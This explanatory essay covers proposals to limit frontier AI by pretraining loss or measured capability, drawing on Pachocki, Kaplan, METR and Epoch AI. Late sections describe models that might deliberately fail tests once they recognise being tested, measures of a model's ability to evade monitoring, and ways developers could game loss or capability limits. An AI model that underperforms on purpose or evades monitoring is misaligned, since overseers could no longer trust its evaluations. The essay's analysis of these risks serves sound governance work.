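Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, and many took far less. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed this in December, as the Chinese outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of the models below that figure were more capable than anything before them. If McCandlish's count covers post-training, all the models below 10²⁶ FLOP fall outside the thresholds in California and New York.

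A limit on pretraining loss would account for better training methods, which a compute limit misses, because loss falls when methods improve even if compute stays the same. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such a limit in November 2026. The other possible replacement for parameter count is measured capability, which researchers now summarize as a single score for each model or as the length of the tasks it can complete.

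### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of what AI can do comes from one process, training a model to predict (or equivalently to compress) a very large body of text, and that other techniques mostly harness the resulting intelligence. If surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, perplexity could serve as a common measure of general intelligence, even once AI does much of the development work.

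Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. One such milestone would be a replacement for the current practice of reading a model's chain of thought for signs of trouble. "We must establish a stopping point," Pachocki told MIT Technology Review, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

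OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019. From GPT-3.5 onwards, it has tested its models on a fixed sample of its own internal code, which it keeps out of training. The number it published, log-perplexity, is the pretraining loss in nats, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). The table gives some points on OpenAI's curve and the geometric mean probability that each loss implies for the correct token.

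| Point on the curve | Loss | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Small changes in loss went with large changes in what the models could do, but the curve doesn't show which abilities to expect at which loss. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at any point on the chart, and Pachocki does not claim to know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. A regulator worried about a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, could not use the curve to decide where to set the limit.

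Loss also fell unevenly. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except in GPT-4.5, a larger model. It began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and kept falling through GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model.

### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's data, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Other reasonable ways of fitting the trend give ratios from 4 to 10, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*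 (2026). Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the newer rate and nearly three years at the older one.

It matters whether this was a one-off recovery or the start of a faster trend. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, argues that it was a recovery. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research paying off at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated and then used computing power that was already available. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to be certain of it.

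Anthropic's loss curve gives some support to the view that much of OpenAI's acceleration was catching up. METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. But a recovery at OpenAI would not explain why Anthropic sped up too. Pachocki thinks a similar rush of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) says AI itself would contribute to those discoveries.

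Some of the bend could also come from the measurement. Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact. He has also objected that newer models train more heavily on code, which would lower their loss on a test made of code more than their loss on other text. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small.

With GPT-4o, OpenAI also switched to a new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. If the new tokenizer produces fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, so the switch could have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The switch alone could not explain a fall that began in 2026.

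### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a lead author on the 2020 scaling-law study, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss "an excellent research tool" and publishes Anthropic's own curve, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

One drawback is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures:

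| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A loss limit of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but they score 130, 133 and 140.

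Among models with similar post-training, lower loss still went with higher capability, much as more parameters did within the GPT-3 family. For example, GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and neither model writes out long reasoning before answering.

For changes made during pretraining, loss is a better guide to capability than parameter count or training compute. If a developer improves prediction by training on more tokens, filtering the text better, distilling from a larger model or adding experts, the loss falls. Even for these changes, loss tracks capability only loosely. Before post-training, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B had nearly the same loss on the Pile, yet DeepSeek-V3 scored 12.6 points higher on the MATH benchmark.

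Kaplan also expects that if a cap on loss stops developers from improving pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, attributes the danger to flaws in reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks with rules for rewarding the model. A flawed environment can reward behaviour that the developer never wanted. The article reports that Anthropic uses thousands of environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica mentions another of Anthropic's concerns, that developers could spend the time under a cap finding better ways to train. Capability might then jump once the limit rose.

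### How much progress a cap would leave

Kaplan's examples show that capability can rise at a fixed loss, but four OpenAI models can't show how fast it usually does. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, posted in November 2026, estimated the rate from 19 open-weight reasoning models. They have between 8 billion and a trillion parameters and came out between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of each model's pretrained version, adjusted it for differences between tokenizers, and fitted:

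ECI score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The constant c, the yearly gain in ECI among models with the same loss, was 6.9 points (95% range 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so progress at fixed loss was 52% as fast (range 35% to 75%). The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in ECI scores.

Ivanov concludes that if the result also holds for the leading closed models, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. By that estimate, three years under a cap would still add about 21 ECI points, slightly more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

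The effect of a cap could be smaller. Ivanov's models come from a period when developers were free to improve pretraining, and a cap would give developers more reason to work on everything else. The sample also consists entirely of reasoning models, so it misses the jump from the switch to reasoning. OpenAI released o3 about 11 months after GPT-4o, and a gain of 22 points in that time is more than three times Ivanov's rate, though the comparison is rough because Anthropic's index is not the same as the public ECI. Another change of that size in post-training would make a cap on loss much less effective.

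Ivanov's results also bear on Ord's objection about code. Ivanov measured loss on web text, on code and on a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses were strongly correlated, and the main result was nearly the same whichever set Ivanov used. So testing on code probably does little to distort the ranking of open-weight models, although OpenAI's models might differ.

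### Checking a loss figure

A developer can track the loss during training and can often predict its final value early on, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. Loss is therefore available almost as early as training compute, but it is much harder for outsiders to verify.

OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own private code, so only the direction and slope of their curves are comparable. Loss per token would not be comparable even on a shared test text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss on each one.

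Two models can predict a passage equally well but have different losses per token because their tokenizers split it differently. If both have a total loss of 1,000 nats, but one tokenizer produces 1,100 tokens and the other 1,300, the losses per token are 0.91 and 0.77. That difference is about as large as all of OpenAI's progress from GPT-4 to the model that produced major results in mathematics. DeepSeek avoided this problem in its test on the Pile by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead of tokens.

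Developers would also need test text that none of their models had seen. Publishing a sample would let it leak into training data, which would lower the loss of some models but not others. An independent body could keep the text secret, or follow Ivanov and use material newer than the training data. Either way, someone outside the company would need access to the pretrained model, which developers of closed models seldom release. The Rupture Brief notes that neither Pachocki's essay nor a later one by Altman and Brockman names an outside verifier.

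### Raising the loss without weakening the model

A cap on loss would give developers a reason to report a higher loss, and Kaplan argues that they could easily do this by changing the training set-up or the test format. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it assigns zero probability to text containing a Z, but it can still be extremely capable.

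A milder version of the trick would be easy to build. Suppose a developer adds a meaningless token to the vocabulary and trains the model to give it a probability of 10% at every position. All the other probabilities shrink by a tenth, so the loss rises by:

−ln 0.9 = 0.105

When the model is in use, the developer's software blocks the meaningless token, so the model answers as it did before. But its reported loss would rise from 0.76 to about 0.865, close to GPT-4.5's. That increase would cancel out eight months of progress at OpenAI's 2026 rate.

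An auditor could easily catch this trick, but would find it harder to object to a developer who left most code out of pretraining and taught the model to program later, when the loss no longer counted. A limit would need a precise definition of where pretraining ends, much as the EU had to define which computation counts as training.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Measuring capability directly avoids most of these problems, but individual benchmarks become less useful as models improve. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-4 scored 86.4% on the exam benchmark MMLU in 2023, about twice GPT-3's score, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% by answering correctly, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores. A benchmark with scores this close to the maximum is saturated, meaning it can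 no longer separate the best models.

The ECI gets around saturation by placing easy and hard benchmarks on one scale. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index that it built on the same principle:

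chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a question has a difficulty of 0 and a = 1, a model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of answering it correctly, and a model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance. If the difficulty is 3 instead, the chances are 12% and 27%. A program looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

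Epoch AI can compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models link those benchmarks together. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that this allows a score to come from any subset of benchmarks. Epoch AI can therefore add harder benchmarks as older ones saturate.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI rescaled its mathematics index to match the ECI, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, a score of 154, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. It estimates that the leading models gain 16.6 points a year, so that range covers about five months of progress.

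Anthropic's version of the index uses around 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks are internal, so outsiders cannot recompute this index as they can the public one. According to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable, because few results connect the internal tests to the external ones.

### Capability and loss sped up at different times

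The best ECI score rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI found that two trends fit the scores best, one for models without reasoning and one for reasoning models, which started higher and rose 2 to 3 times as fast. But the acceleration depends on what the tests cover. An index that Epoch AI built from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration. The measures that did accelerate were mostly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

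*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's running page of comments, breaks the ECI down by company. The slope of OpenAI's trend roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The index shows these speed-ups but does not identify their causes. Many people attributed Anthropic's to AI agents helping with AI development, but nostalgebraist suggests it could simply be due to the switch to large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic made later than OpenAI.

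OpenAI's loss and capability trends changed at different times. Its capability scores began rising faster in 2024, while its loss hardly changed. In 2026 its loss began falling about seven times faster, but METR found no matching change in the ECI or the METR Capability Index. The METR researchers had expected one, since better prediction should bring better results.

A METR research note of 5 December, described by Techkoll, suggests that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Improving that skill can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss, and the balance between these gains and those from pretraining may have shifted over time. If so, capability could have improved at a steady pace in 2026 because gains from longer reasoning slowed as gains from pretraining picked up. The note presents this as a possible explanation, and METR reviews such notes less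 thoroughly than its reports. The other possibility is that the loss on OpenAI's internal code exaggerates how much its models improved.

### Time horizons

An ECI score is hard to relate to actual work. METR's time horizon is more concrete. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people.

METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then has the model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. Suppose the curve gives a model a 90% chance of success on tasks that take people 10 minutes, 50% on tasks of 2 hours and 23% on tasks of 8 hours. Its time horizon is 2 hours, the human time at which its chance of success is 50%. The model may finish a task of that length in minutes, and it fails half of them.

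In March 2025, METR estimated that the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase per year. Public models reach up to 27 hours on a set of new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks, and they are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

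Most of the tasks involve software, so a horizon of 27 hours is weak evidence of how a model would do in a hospital or a law firm. The method also becomes more expensive as models improve. At the current pace, the horizon would pass 270 hours within a year. One person would need almost seven weeks of full-time work to attempt a task of that length, and METR would need several people to attempt each of many such tasks. Human working time also becomes a less natural unit for a model's ability once the model outperforms the people who set the baseline.

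### Late results and low scores

Of the four tests for a proxy, measured capability does best on ranking models of different designs and worst on being available early. A developer can test unfinished versions of a model, but the final result depends on post-training that has not happened yet. Forecasts help only a little. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* predicted a general rating from a model's release date, then benchmark scores from that rating. A developer can use this method to roughly estimate what the best models will be able to do by a certain date, but not to determine whether the particular model in training will be dangerous.

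Apollo Research also made two sets of forecasts, one for agents with little optimization and a higher one for agents with carefully tuned tools, prompts and surrounding software. Performance can differ greatly between such set-ups. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) concerns GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing problems in mathematics but did badly on a set of simple puzzle games. Its score tripled when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning between moves and turned on compaction, which condenses a long session so that it still fits within the amount of text the model can process. On one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these settings.

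OpenAI wanted a higher score, so it had a reason to look for the missing settings. A developer trying to stay under a capability limit would have the opposite incentive and could get a low score just by leaving those settings off. Limiting the number of tokens would also lower the score, since AISI found that some cybersecurity tasks became solvable only with a budget of 50 million tokens. A rule based on measured capability would therefore have to specify how hard the testers must try, and would ideally leave the testing to someone who doesn't benefit from a low score.

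A model might also fail a test deliberately if it recognizes that it is being tested. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when developers are testing or training them, and current methods of checking their alignment to become less reliable. Deliberate failure is probably less of a problem for pretraining loss, which is calculated from the probabilities a model gives to ordinary text before reinforcement learning has taught it to pursue rewards.

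Outsiders can run their own tests on released models, which makes capability easier to verify than loss. They can't do this for models that a company uses only internally. Anthropic's December charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, and outsiders could not test it.

### Kaplan's combination of measures

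Kaplan proposes tracking three measures alongside pretraining loss: a model's overall capability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These would cover much of what loss leaves out. For example, a capability score would have reflected o3's capability. Loss would still be useful because it could indicate a stronger pretrained model months before anyone could test the finished one. Anthropic says it will share data with OpenAI and other developers.

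How much it helps to combine measures depends on the rule for using them. If a developer has to stop when any one measure crosses its limit, it can evade the rule only by holding down all of them at once. If it has to stop only when every measure has crossed, it only needs to hold down the easiest one, so the combination is weaker than any single limit.

Two of Kaplan's measures concern risk more directly than general capability does. A model that can evade monitoring is dangerous even if its benchmark scores are ordinary, and AI that speeds up research could make any fixed limit obsolete sooner. Outsiders would also find these two measures the hardest to check, because they depend on internal records.

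Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to report how much of its research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. The company also plans to have evaluators from several independent organizations work inside it, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

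METR has already tried this kind of assessment. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw confidential data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained quite uncertain about how to combine it.
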